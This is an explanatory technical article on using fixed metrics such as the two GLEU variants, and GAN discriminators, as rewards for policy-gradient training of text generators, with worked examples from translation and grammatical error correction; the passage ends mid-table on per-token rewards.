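# Discriminators and fixed metrics such as GLEU as rewards for training text generators

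## How can a score train a text generator?

A text generator is a neural network that turns an input, such as a German sentence or a learner's essay, into new text. Researchers usually train it to copy human-written outputs, called references, word by word. From about 2015, they also tried letting the network write whole sentences of its own, scoring each one, and adjusting the network to make high-scoring sentences more probable. This score, called the reward, can come from a fixed formula that compares the sentence with a reference, or from a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell human text from the generator's.

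### Copying references, one token at a time

A generator writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The translation system that Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, described splits "feud" into "fe" and "ud", for instance. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input $x$ and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole sentence $y$ is the product of these steps:

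$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A separate rule, the decoding algorithm, turns the probabilities into text. It may pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding), keep several high-probability partial sentences at each step (beam search), or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities (sampling). *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) still treats a language model as a next-token predictor plus a decoding algorithm.

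Maximum likelihood training raises the logarithm of the reference's probability, which is a sum with one term per token. If the model gives the three tokens of a reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the reference's probability is their product, 0.1, and the update raises all three token probabilities. The method is stable and takes little compute because every token of every reference provides a training signal.

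Training a generator to predict the next token of human-written text has drawn two complaints. The first is that during training the network predicts each token after a correct, human-written beginning, but in use it continues its own text, mistakes included. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that errors can then accumulate along the sentence, and Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named the mismatch exposure bias. Bengio and colleagues proposed replacing some of the correct previous tokens with the generator's own during training, but the target still came from the reference. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that if the reference is "I took a long walk" and the generator has already written "I took a walk", the generator is then trained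 to write "walk" a second time.

Researchers still disagree about how much damage exposure bias does. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports a limited loss of quality that did not grow as the text got longer, apparently because language models often recover from a bad beginning. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, concluded that the errors accumulate and harm the text, and that perplexity, the standard measure of a model's uncertainty about the next word, does not capture this. Exposure bias alone is therefore a shaky reason to give up likelihood.

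The other complaint, which is harder to dismiss, is that likelihood training scores single tokens against one reference, while readers judge sentences. A good paraphrase that uses other words gets no credit. Wu and colleagues at Google added that the objective does not rank wrong outputs. A near miss should be more probable than nonsense, but neither occurs in the training data, so nothing in the training separates them.

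### Scores for whole sentences

Most automatic scores count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. BLEU, the standard score in machine translation, computes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, for runs of one to four tokens. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is too short. The score runs from 0 to 1, though most tables multiply it by 100. BLEU's designers meant it for a whole test set. When it is applied to a single sentence, the geometric mean is zero if there are no matches at any one length, such as four tokens. Researchers who use BLEU as a reward therefore smooth it, and the Google team replaced it with its own sentence score, one of two different metrics called GLEU.

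The other GLEU is a metric for grammatical error correction, the task of rewriting a sentence, often a language learner's, so that it is correct and, in newer versions of the task, fluent. *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning* (Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme, 2017) includes an example with the words "use there idea for a way to success". The human corrector changed "there" to "their", "idea" to "ideas" and "for" to "as", producing "use their ideas as a way to success".

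Many evaluations of this task score edits instead of n-grams. Precision $P$ is the share of the system's edits that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of the needed edits that it makes. F0.5 combines them with more weight on precision:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

A system that changes only "there" to "their" has precision 1 and recall 1/3, and scores 0.71. A system that makes all three correct edits and three wrong ones has precision 0.5 and recall 1, and scores 0.56. If precision and recall had equal weight, the first would score 0.50 and the second 0.67. The score favours precision because a false correction is judged to harm users more than a missed one.

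### From a score to an update

None of these scores fits ordinary neural training, which needs a derivative, the rate at which the score changes as a parameter changes. BLEU, for example, counts matches between discrete tokens, and a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the decoded sentence and its score unchanged.

The way out is to work on the average reward instead of the reward of one sentence. Let $r(y)$ be the reward of a finished sentence. The expected reward over everything the generator might write is

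$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

The reward of a given sentence is simply a number and does not depend on $\theta$. Only the sentence's probability does, and that is a smooth function of the parameters. Differentiating therefore gives $\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Since the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, one can write $\nabla p$ as $p\,\nabla \log p$, and the sum becomes an average again:

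$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. It uses the value of $r$, but we don't have to differentiate $r$ or know its formula. The derivation doesn't require a reference either. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) applies the same gradient when the learner receives feedback on only one output per input.

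The average covers too many sentences to compute exactly, since a vocabulary of 10,000 gives 10^40 sequences of ten tokens. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples a few sentences from the generator and averages over those. The estimate is noisy but right on average.

Training with a score looks much like maximum likelihood training. The generator writes a sentence, treats it as the reference, and takes a likelihood step scaled by the reward. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Text Generation*, describe maximum likelihood as the case in which the sentences come from humans and the reward is always 1. The basic method gives every token in the sampled sentence the same weight, so rewarding a good sentence with one bad word reinforces the bad word too.

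### Subtracting a baseline

Rewards such as BLEU are never negative, so a raw update pushes up every sentence the generator happens to sample, poor ones included. The standard correction subtracts a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward. Take four sampled outputs with rewards 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, whose mean is 0.5:

| Sampled output | Reward | Reward minus mean | Push on its probability |
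|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.4 | up |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | none |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | slightly down |
| D | 0.2 | −0.3 | down |

The update adds up the gradients of the four log-probabilities with the weights in the third column. Output D, which would have gained from the raw reward of 0.2, now loses. The subtraction does not bend the expected direction of training. Probabilities always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0, and a constant subtracted from every reward cancels on average. (Using the mean of the same four samples shrinks the expected step by a quarter, because each sample also enters its own baseline, but leaves its direction alone.)

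Sakaguchi and colleagues drew 20 outputs per sentence and subtracted their mean reward, the Google team drew 15, and Ranzato and colleagues drew one and trained a small regressor to predict its reward. Whether such a baseline helps depends on the setting. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) added a learned baseline, and English–German BLEU rose only from 27.23 to 27.25. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) subtracted a running average and also saw little gain when the generator stayed on familiar data (34.24 to 34.40). But when they moved a generator to a new kind of text, the same subtraction raised BLEU from 22.62 to 24.53. They attributed this gain to negative weights, which let training move away from bad samples.

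### Why likelihood stays in the recipe

A reward can only rank the sentences that the generator samples. A network with random parameters writes gibberish that all earns about zero, so the reward can't favor one sentence over another. Ranzato and colleagues compared random and trained networks by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among. A random network has a perplexity of about 10,000, the size of the whole vocabulary, while a good trained one has a perplexity of 50. They never got REINFORCE to converge from a random start in a reasonable time.

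Practitioners train the generator with likelihood first, then with the reward. Sakaguchi and colleagues made 600,000 likelihood updates followed by 600,000 reward updates. Ranzato and colleagues switched gradually, using a method they called MIXER. After the likelihood phase, they applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three tokens of each sentence, then to a few more at a time, until it covered the entire sentence. With greedy decoding, MIXER scored 20.73 BLEU on translation, compared with 17.74 for likelihood training alone.

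Many systems also keep a likelihood term during the reward phase so that noisy rewards don't move the generator too far from human text. The Google team added the likelihood objective with a weight of 0.017. In 2018, Wu, Tian and colleagues tried several mixtures and got the best results with weights of 0.3 for likelihood and 0.7 for reward, which raised BLEU from 27.23 to 27.48 on English–German and from 24.72 to 25.04 on Chinese–English. Raising the likelihood weight further did not help. The two teams' weights are not comparable, because Wu, Tian and colleagues multiplied each sentence's BLEU by the length of the reference, which made their rewards much larger.

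### Minimum risk training

Translation researchers often use minimum risk training, a close relative of REINFORCE. The method was already common in older statistical translation systems when *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) applied it to neural ones. Risk means expected loss, so if the loss is the negative of the reward, minimising risk maximises expected reward. In the paper's toy example, three candidate translations have rewards of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected reward of 0.50, and shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 raises it to 0.83.

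The difference lies in the approximation. Shen and colleagues sampled up to 100 candidates per sentence, threw out duplicates, added the reference, and rescaled the probabilities so that they summed to 1 within this small set $S$:

$$Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

Shen and colleagues then maximised the average reward under $Q$. In the gradient, each candidate's weight is proportional to $Q(y)$ times the difference between its reward and the average reward under $Q$, so the average serves as a built-in baseline. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how sharply $Q$ favours probable candidates. They settled on 0.005, which makes the candidates count almost equally. If the candidates counted exactly equally, outputs A to D above would get the same weights as before, +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3, up to a common factor.

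Sakaguchi and colleagues accordingly called minimum risk training a special case of the policy gradient. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) disputed this in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, proving that the common version of minimum risk training does not maximise expected reward and may settle on parameters that are not even a local maximum of it. This is because raising one candidate's share must lower another's within the candidate set, whereas real probability can come from any sentence. Their mathematics is right, but the method has worked despite the bias. It raised the Chinese–English system of Shen and colleagues from 30.48 to 36.71 BLEU on the validation data. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's new-domain experiment it reached 27.08, against 24.53 for the policy gradient with a baseline, though it used five samples per sentence instead of one.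 The two methods also differ less than their names suggest, since the pseudocode that Sakaguchi and colleagues published for their "reinforcement learning" rescales the sampled probabilities much as minimum risk training does.

### The number itself

Either procedure can use any numerical score as the reward, and the choice of score affects what the generator learns. Ranzato and colleagues trained headline generators on two rewards, BLEU and ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's two-word runs that the output contains. The generator trained on BLEU reached 9.32 BLEU. The one trained on ROUGE-2 had the best ROUGE-2 score but reached only 5.80 BLEU, below the 8.16 from plain likelihood training. The results differed this much even though both rewards count words that overlap with a reference. A discriminator differs from these metrics much more than they differ from each other, because it learns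 its scoring standard from examples of human text and can keep revising it while the generator trains.

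## What is GLEU, and what does it reward?

The two metrics called GLEU, one for translation and one for error correction, can give the same output quite different scores, so readers can't tell from the name alone what a generator learned to do. Mutton, Dras and colleagues (2007) had already used the name in *GLEU* for an unrelated metric that estimated only fluency, using parser output.

### GLEU for translation

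Wu and colleagues at Google designed their GLEU as a reward for single sentences. It pools all runs of one to four tokens in the output, does the same for the reference, and counts the matches $m$. Precision is $m$ divided by the number of n-grams in the output, $n_C$. Recall is $m$ divided by the number in the reference, $n_R$. The score is the smaller of the two:

$$\text{GLEU (translation)} = \min\left(\frac{m}{n_C}, \frac{m}{n_R}\right) = \frac{m}{\max(n_C, n_R)}$$

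A sentence of $L$ tokens has $4L - 6$ n-grams of one to four tokens if $L$ is at least four, so a sentence of five tokens has 14.

Taking the minimum of precision and recall penalizes outputs that are too short or too long. Suppose the reference is "He went to school yesterday". The output "He went" has perfect precision, because all three of its n-grams occur in the reference, but its recall is 3/14, so it scores 0.21. "He went to school yesterday with friends" has perfect recall, but only 14 of its 22 n-grams match, so it scores 0.64. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and stays the same if the output and the reference are swapped. It ignores the source sentence.

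### GLEU for error correction

A learner's sentence and its correction share most of their words, so a system that changes nothing matches most of the reference. *Ground Truth for Grammatical Error Correction Metrics* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2015) applied BLEU to the outputs of twelve systems from a 2014 competition and to the learners' original text. The original text ranked second out of thirteen by BLEU score, but human judges ranked it fifth. Translation does not have this problem because a word left in the source language is nearly always a mistake.

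Napoles and colleagues therefore added the source sentence to the formula. Their 2015 version gave extra credit for output n-grams that are in the reference but not in the source. It also subtracted a penalty, multiplied by an adjustable weight $\lambda$, for n-grams that the output kept from the source but the reference dropped.

They withdrew this version a year later. *GLEU Without Tuning* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2016) explained that $\lambda$ needed a new value whenever the number of references changed. More references contain more distinct n-grams, so more of the source's n-grams appear in at least one reference. Fewer then count as errors left in place, which shrinks the penalty, and $\lambda$ must be increased to restore it.

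The 2016 version has neither the extra credit nor the weight. Let $C$ be the output, $S$ the source and $R$ the reference. Write $\#_{C,R}(g)$ for the number of times that $C$ and $R$ both contain the n-gram $g$, that is, the smaller of its two counts. For each length $n$ from one to four, the precision is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g \in C \cap R} \#_{C,R}(g) \;-\; \sum_{g \in C \cap S} \max\big[0,\ \#_{C,S}(g) - \#_{C,R}(g)\big]}{\sum_{g \in C} \#_C(g)}$$

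If no n-gram repeats, each n-gram of the output simply adds 1 when the reference contains it, subtracts 1 when it comes from the source and the reference lacks it, and adds 0 when it is in neither. The four precisions then go into the BLEU formula:

$$\text{GLEU (correction)} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right)$$

The brevity penalty $BP$ is 1 if the output is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is $e^{1 - r/c}$, where $c$ is the output length and $r$ is the reference length.

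The weight of 1/4 needs a remark, because Sakaguchi and colleagues printed $1/n$ in its place when they used GLEU as a reward. That would give single words four times the weight of four-word runs, and the weights would sum to 2.08 instead of 1. The 2016 paper puts its precision into "the standard BLEU equation", and the 2015 paper states the weights as $1/N$ with $N = 4$. Chollampatt and Ng (2018), in *A Reassessment of Reference-Based Grammatical Error Correction Metrics*, print $1/N$ too. The $1/n$ is probably a misprint, since Sakaguchi was also an author of both earlier papers. (The 2015 paper has a slip of its own: it prints the fraction in the brevity penalty upside down, which would reward short outputs.)

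The survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) warns that researchers often cite the 2015 paper for GLEU but compute it with the 2016 formula.

### One example under both scores

If the generator returns the source "He go to school yesterday" unchanged and the reference is "He went to school yesterday", the output matches the reference on four of its five words, two of its four bigrams ("to school" and "school yesterday"), one of its three trigrams and neither of its two four-word runs. The total is 7 matches out of 14, so GLEU (translation) is 0.5.

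GLEU (correction) starts from the same matches and subtracts every n-gram that contains "go":

| n-gram length | Matches | Kept errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −2/2 |

The logarithm of zero or of a negative number does not exist as a usable value, so programs set the score to 0.

A correct rewrite that moves one word scores better on both metrics. With all sentences in lower case, "Yesterday he went to school" matches the reference in 5 words, 3 bigrams, 2 trigrams and 1 four-word run, so GLEU (translation) is 11/14, or 0.79. The penalty doesn't apply, so GLEU (correction) is the fourth root of 1 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 0.71. Both metrics give this correct sentence less than full marks because its word order differs from the reference. If matching is case-sensitive, "Yesterday" no longer matches "yesterday" and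 "he" no longer matches "He". GLEU (translation) then drops to 6/14, or 0.43, which is below the ungrammatical source's 0.5.

A wrong edit shows the main difference between the metrics. The table compares four lowercase outputs. Its last column uses the smoothing described below, which replaces each zero or negative numerator with 1.

| Output | GLEU (translation) | GLEU (correction), unsmoothed | GLEU (correction), smoothed |
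|---|---|---|---|
| he went to school yesterday | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| yesterday he went to school | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| he goes to school yesterday | 0.50 | 0 | 0.51 |
| he go to school yesterday | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |

Neither "go" nor "goes" matches the reference word "went", so GLEU (translation) gives them the same score. Smoothed GLEU (correction) gives "goes" a higher score because its penalty applies only to "go", which appears in the source. Smoothed GLEU (correction) therefore rewards changing a faulty word even when the new word is also wrong.

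### How much editing the penalty encourages

The formula determines the size of this incentive. If the words around a given word match the reference, each n-gram containing that word scores +1 when the word is correct in the output, whether the model kept it or fixed it. The n-gram scores 0 if the model spoiled a correct word and −1 if it left an error in place. Missing an error therefore lowers the score by two points per n-gram, twice as much as a needless change. F0.5 instead penalizes needless changes more heavily than missed errors.

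Let $q$ be the probability that the reference changes the word, and suppose that when it does, a replacement matches the reference's choice half the time. Keeping the word scores $1 - 2q$ on average, and replacing it scores $q/2$, so replacing scores higher once $q$ exceeds 40%. Plain BLEU precision has no penalty for keeping a word that the reference changes, so keeping the word scores $1 - q$ and the threshold is 67%. A generator trained on GLEU (correction) should therefore edit more freely than one trained on BLEU.

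The human judgements of 2015 gave little support to such a penalty. Napoles and colleagues got the best agreement with their judges at $\lambda = 0$, which means no penalty, and a weight of 0.1 cut one correlation from 0.542 to 0.200. The 2016 formula restored the penalty with a weight of 1 but left out the extra credit that had accompanied it. The two versions differ enough that the earlier result does not show the later one is wrong, but the weight of 1 was chosen for simplicity and was not fitted to readers' preferences.

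### From a corpus to a single sentence

GLEU (correction), like BLEU, is a corpus metric. The standard program adds up the numerators and denominators of $p_n$ separately over all sentences of a test set and takes logarithms only at the end. Across a thousand sentences, these sums are almost never zero. On single sentences, GLEU (correction) has the same problem with zeros as BLEU, as "he goes to school yesterday" showed.

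Chollampatt and Ng smoothed their sentence scores by replacing each zero count with one. The code in Hugging Face's *gleu / gleu.py*, a port of the original program, does the same after raising negative counts to zero. The unchanged sentence above then has precisions of 3/5, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, which give a score of 0.40. This fix is crude because one match and no match now count the same. A five-word output that shares nothing with a five-word reference still scores 0.30, and for twenty words the minimum is 0.05. The baseline removes most of this offset among outputs for the same source sentence, but the range of scores between a bad output and a good one is narrower for short sentences.

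The translation version of GLEU doesn't need smoothing because it pools n-grams of all lengths before dividing, so a sentence without a four-word match still gets credit for any shorter matches.

Averaging sentence scores does not give the corpus score, even when the sentence score is well behaved. If the unchanged sentence is paired with a ten-word sentence that the generator corrects perfectly, the unsmoothed sentence scores of GLEU (correction) are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, while pooling the counts gives 0.68. For GLEU (translation), the average is 0.75. Its corpus version, which the programming library NLTK documents from an email by Mike Schuster of the Google team, adds up matches and totals before dividing and gives 41/48, or 0.85. Pooling gives long sentences more weight, so training on the average sentence reward optimizes a slightly different quantity from the corpus score that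 papers report.

GLEU scores also depend on which program computes them. gec-metrics' *Source code for gec_metrics.metrics.gleu*, part of a library of error-correction metrics, documents an error in the official program, which ignores how often an n-gram occurs when it computes the penalty. If a learner writes "to to school" and the generator leaves the doubled "to", the formula cancels the one matching "to", but the official program keeps the match. Both still penalise the bigram "to to". The library does not smooth sentence scores, so it gives the unchanged sentence 0 instead of 0.40. The Hugging Face port has a more serious fault. Its scoring routine accepts no source sentences and loads the references in their place, so for a single sentence with one reference the penalty is always zero and the score is just BLEU.

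### Several references

A test set often has several reference corrections for each sentence. BLEU counts a match with any of them, and many edit-based scorers use the reference that best matches the output. GLEU (correction) draws one reference per sentence at random, scores the whole test set, and averages over 500 such draws. For single sentences, the current practice is simply to average the score over all references, as *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) does.

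Because GLEU averages over references, an output can copy one expert's correction exactly and still score below 1. Suppose a second expert corrects the example to "yesterday he went to school". The plain fix, "he went to school yesterday", scores 1 against the first expert but 0.54 against the second. It keeps "school yesterday" and "to school yesterday" from the source, and GLEU counts these as uncorrected errors because they don't appear in the second expert's version. The plain fix therefore averages 0.77, while the rewrite averages 0.85, with 0.71 against the first expert and 1 against the second. A reference that rearranges a sentence for style thus lowers the score of a careful, minimal correction.

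*A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) argues that this treatment ignores how references relate to each other and that some are more plausible than others. It still calls GLEU the most widely used fluency-oriented metric.

### Agreement with human judges

For their 2015 study, Napoles and colleagues had three native English speakers rank outputs four at a time. They turned the resulting 28,146 pairwise comparisons into one ranking of the twelve competition systems and the uncorrected source. The 2016 version of GLEU has a Pearson correlation of 0.549 and a Spearman correlation of 0.401 with that ranking, against −0.125 and −0.225 for BLEU. Pearson's $r$ measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's $\rho$ compares only their order. The 2016 table labels the coefficients only $r$ and $\rho$.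 Their names come from the 2015 paper, and applying Spearman's formula to the published ranks gives 0.401.

GLEU clearly outperforms BLEU in these data, but it agrees only modestly with human judges. It ranked the judges' third-place system twelfth and moved the uncorrected source from fifth to eleventh, as expected from the penalty. The revision's rank correlation with the judges was lower than the 2015 version's 0.555 and slightly lower than the 0.429 of MaxMatch (M²), the standard scorer at the time, which extracts a system's edits and computes F0.5. Napoles and colleagues recommended the revision because it needed no tuning.

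One example, scored with the 2015 version of GLEU, suggests why the metric and human judges can rank outputs differently. A learner had written "We may in actual fact communicating with a hoax Facebook acccount". One system inserted the missing "be" but left the misspelling. Another fixed the spelling but left the verb broken and added a new error, "a fake accounts". The judges ranked the first output higher, but GLEU gave it 0.62 and the second 0.64. GLEU counts all n-grams the same, whether they contain a main verb or a comma.

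Chollampatt and Ng then tested whether GLEU's lead over M² was real. On a larger set of judgements of the same systems, GLEU had the higher Pearson correlation (0.691 against 0.623) and M² the higher Spearman correlation (0.687 against 0.407). When they removed the worst system, GLEU's Pearson correlation fell to 0.500, below the 0.593 of M². Their significance tests did not show that either metric was better. This is unsurprising with only thirteen data points, which are also too few for the third decimal of these correlations to be meaningful.

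Newer systems change the picture twice over. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, built a benchmark called SEEDA with human ratings of eleven neural correction systems, OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5, and two sets of human corrections, one with minimal edits and one rewritten for fluency. GLEU did well on the neural systems and the minimal human edits. Its Pearson correlation collapsed when GPT-3.5 and the fluent human corrections joined the comparison:

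| Corrections compared | $r$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 systems and source (Napoles and colleagues) | 0.549 | 0.401 |
| Neural systems and minimal human edits (Kobayashi and colleagues) | 0.847 | 0.886 |
| The same, plus GPT-3.5 and fluent human corrections | −0.039 | 0.475 |
| The same, scored with 14 more references | 0.275 | 0.700 |

The judges had ranked the fluent human corrections first and GPT-3.5 second, both far ahead of the rest. These outputs depart most from the source, so they have the most ways to differ from the wording of a reference. More references help, but not enough. SOME, a reference-free metric trained on human ratings, kept a Pearson correlation of 0.931 on the same outputs. M² fell to −0.239, lower than GLEU, although Kobayashi and colleagues compared it with ratings of individual edits. GLEU can correlate very strongly with human judgments when the systems stay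 closer to the source. *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction* (2023) cites a study of Czech systems in which GLEU and three other metrics had Pearson correlations between 0.95 and 0.98.

For training, correlations across whole systems matter less than agreement on single sentences, because the policy gradient compares several outputs for the same source. Kobayashi and colleagues also measured sentence-level agreement. GLEU picked the output that people preferred in 67% of pairs, and in 61% with the fluent corrections included, where guessing would get about half. SOME reached 77% and 76%. The human judges agreed only moderately with each other, so no metric could come near 100%. Still, a generator trained on GLEU gets the wrong sign for roughly one comparison in three. It has to rely on these errors averaging out over many sentences, which they will not do if they are all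 biased against fluent rewriting.

GLEU (translation) has no comparable record. Wu and colleagues reported that it correlates "quite well" with BLEU over a whole corpus, but that correlation measures agreement with another metric and doesn't directly show whether readers would agree with GLEU's scores.

In error correction, the 2026 papers still include GLEU, mostly as a baseline. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) includes it among the reference-based metrics it tests on SEEDA. *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (2026) gives GLEU an accuracy of 0.61 on the pairs with fluent corrections, the same figure as in 2024. It reports an average of 0.84 for a reward model, a language model trained to predict which correction people prefer. That model was trained on other judgements from the same benchmark, so some of its lead may come from having trained on data from the same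 raters and systems.

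## How does a discriminator produce a reward?

A discriminator learns from examples of human text and of the generator's text, so it doesn't need the human ratings that metrics such as SOME learn from. Its output $D$ is its estimate of the probability that a human wrote the text, and the reward is $D$ or some function of it. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method of training a generator against a discriminator, which first succeeded with images. An image generator can use the discriminator's derivative directly because pixel values can change by small amounts. Words are discrete, so *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) instead uses $D$ in the policy gradient, which needs only the value of the reward.

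### One objective for two networks

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a human writes the text $y$ for the input $x$, and $q(y \mid x)$ the probability that the generator does. Both networks train on the same quantity, which the discriminator raises and the generator lowers:

$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p}\big[\log D(x, y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y' \sim q}\big[\log\big(1 - D(x, y')\big)\big]$$

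The first term is highest when $D$ is close to 1 on references, and the second when $D$ is close to 0 on the generator's outputs. The discriminator therefore has the ordinary objective of a two-way classifier.

The generator affects only the second term, $\log(1 - D)$, and is trained to lower it, so its reward is $-\log(1 - D)$. *Adversarial Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2017) used this reward for translation, and *Adversarial Grammatical Error Correction* (Raheja and Alikaniotis, 2020) used it for error correction. The reward is 0 when $D$ is 0, which means the text is rated as certainly machine-written. It rises to 0.69 when $D$ is 0.5 and 2.30 when $D$ is 0.9, and it has no upper limit. Yu and colleagues used $D$ itself as the reward, which cannot exceed 1.

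### The training loop

The systems differ in their details, but all three follow roughly these steps:

1. Train the generator with maximum likelihood until it stops improving.
2. Run it on the training inputs. Its outputs become the negative examples, and the references are the positive ones.
3. Train the discriminator on both kinds until it reaches a chosen accuracy.
4. Sample new outputs, compute their rewards from $D$, and update the generator with the policy gradient.
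5. Train the discriminator on fresh outputs and return to step 4.

As with fixed metrics, likelihood training continues alongside the reward. Wu, Xia and colleagues used likelihood training on a random half of the batches, and Raheja and Alikaniotis used it on about 60%. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation with Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Nets*, followed every reward update with a likelihood update on the reference. All three teams found that this made training more stable. Raheja and Alikaniotis reported that training on the discriminator's reward alone was unstable even when the generator started from a good likelihood model.

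The fifth step separates this method from training against a frozen discriminator. Once the generator has changed, a discriminator trained only on its old outputs has learned to detect a kind of text that the generator no longer writes. Yu and colleagues saw this in an artificial task, where text from a randomly initialised network stood in for human writing. When they updated the generator many times between discriminator updates, it improved quickly at first, but then the outdated discriminator began to mislead it. Training was stable when they updated the discriminator after each round. Training the discriminator on several fresh sets of negative examples per round improved the results further.

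How the negative examples are generated also matters. Wu, Xia and colleagues generated theirs with beam search, but during policy gradient training the discriminator scores sampled sentences, which are more varied and often worse. Their discriminator was therefore trained to recognise somewhat different texts from the ones it had to score.

### What the number measures

Consider one text $y$, and suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of human and generated examples. The text contributes $p \log D + q \log(1 - D)$ to the objective. The derivative with respect to $D$ is $p/D - q/(1 - D)$, and it is zero at

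$$D = \frac{p}{p + q}$$

This is the best possible discriminator. The derivation, which *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) includes as an exercise, assumes that the discriminator can choose $D$ for each text independently of every other text. Since $1 - D$ is then $q/(p+q)$, the reward becomes

$$-\log(1 - D) = \log\left(1 + \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

If humans write a text with probability 0.3 and the generator with probability 0.1, $D$ is 0.75 and the reward is 1.39. If the probabilities are swapped, $D$ is 0.25 and the reward is 0.29. The second text may be just as good as the first, but its reward is lower because the generator writes it three times as often as people do.

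So the reward measures how far the generator under-produces a text relative to humans. Quality enters only because people seldom write bad text. Suppose the input is "He go to school yesterday", and humans and the generator correct it with these (invented) probabilities:

| Output | Human $p$ | Generator $q$ | $D$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He went to school yesterday | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
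| Yesterday he went to school | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.79 |
| He go to school yesterday | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.80 | 1.61 |
| He school yesterday | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Nine people in ten would make the plain correction, but it earns much less than the rearranged one. It also earns less than the uncorrected sentence, because human correctors overlook the error four times as often as this generator does. The average reward is also close to 0.7, so training with that average subtracted leaves the probability of the plain correction about the same and raises the probability of the two rarer outputs.

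These rewards change during training. As the generator writes "Yesterday he went to school" more often, $q$ rises, and a retrained discriminator gives the sentence a lower reward. When $q$ equals $p$ for every text, $D$ is 1/2 everywhere and every output gets a reward of 0.69. Subtracting the baseline then leaves zero, so the generator stops changing. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that $q = p$ is the optimum of the min-max objective.

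Real discriminators can only approximate this formula. Most training inputs come with a single reference, so the data doesn't show how often people choose each good answer, and the network has to infer this from similar sentences. An example from Wu, Xia and colleagues shows how rough the result can be. For one German sentence, the likelihood-trained generator's translation got a $D$ of 0.14. After adversarial training, the translation got 0.67, although it contained the odd phrase "as far as it is to be something" where the human translator had written "as far as i 'm concerned".

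Researchers have also tried other functions of $D$. Lu and colleagues describe a system called MaliGAN, whose reward is $D/(1-D)$. With the best discriminator this equals $p/q$, so the two cases above would earn 3 and 0.33. All these rewards rank texts in the same order, but MaliGAN's has a curious property. In the policy gradient, each text's weight is its probability times its reward, $q \cdot (p/q) = p$, and the gradient becomes

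$$\sum_y q\,\frac{p}{q}\,\nabla \log q = \sum_y p\,\nabla \log q$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of maximum likelihood training, so using this reward with a perfect discriminator would be equivalent to maximum likelihood training with noisier gradient estimates.

### Credit for single tokens

This kind of discriminator scores only finished texts, so the score doesn't identify which word lowered it. For example, if the generator samples "he went to school yesterdays", $D$ may be 0.2 because of the last token alone.

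Yu and colleagues estimated a separate reward for each token. After each one, a copy of the generator completes the sentence $N$ times by random sampling, the discriminator scores all the completions, and the average becomes the reward of the token just written:

$$Q(y_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(y_1, \dots, y_t, \text{completion}_n\big)$$

The last token needs no completions and gets the $D$ of the finished sentence. The example might then look like this, with 0.5 as the baseline:

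| Written so far | Average $D$ | Minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| he | 0.5 | 0 |
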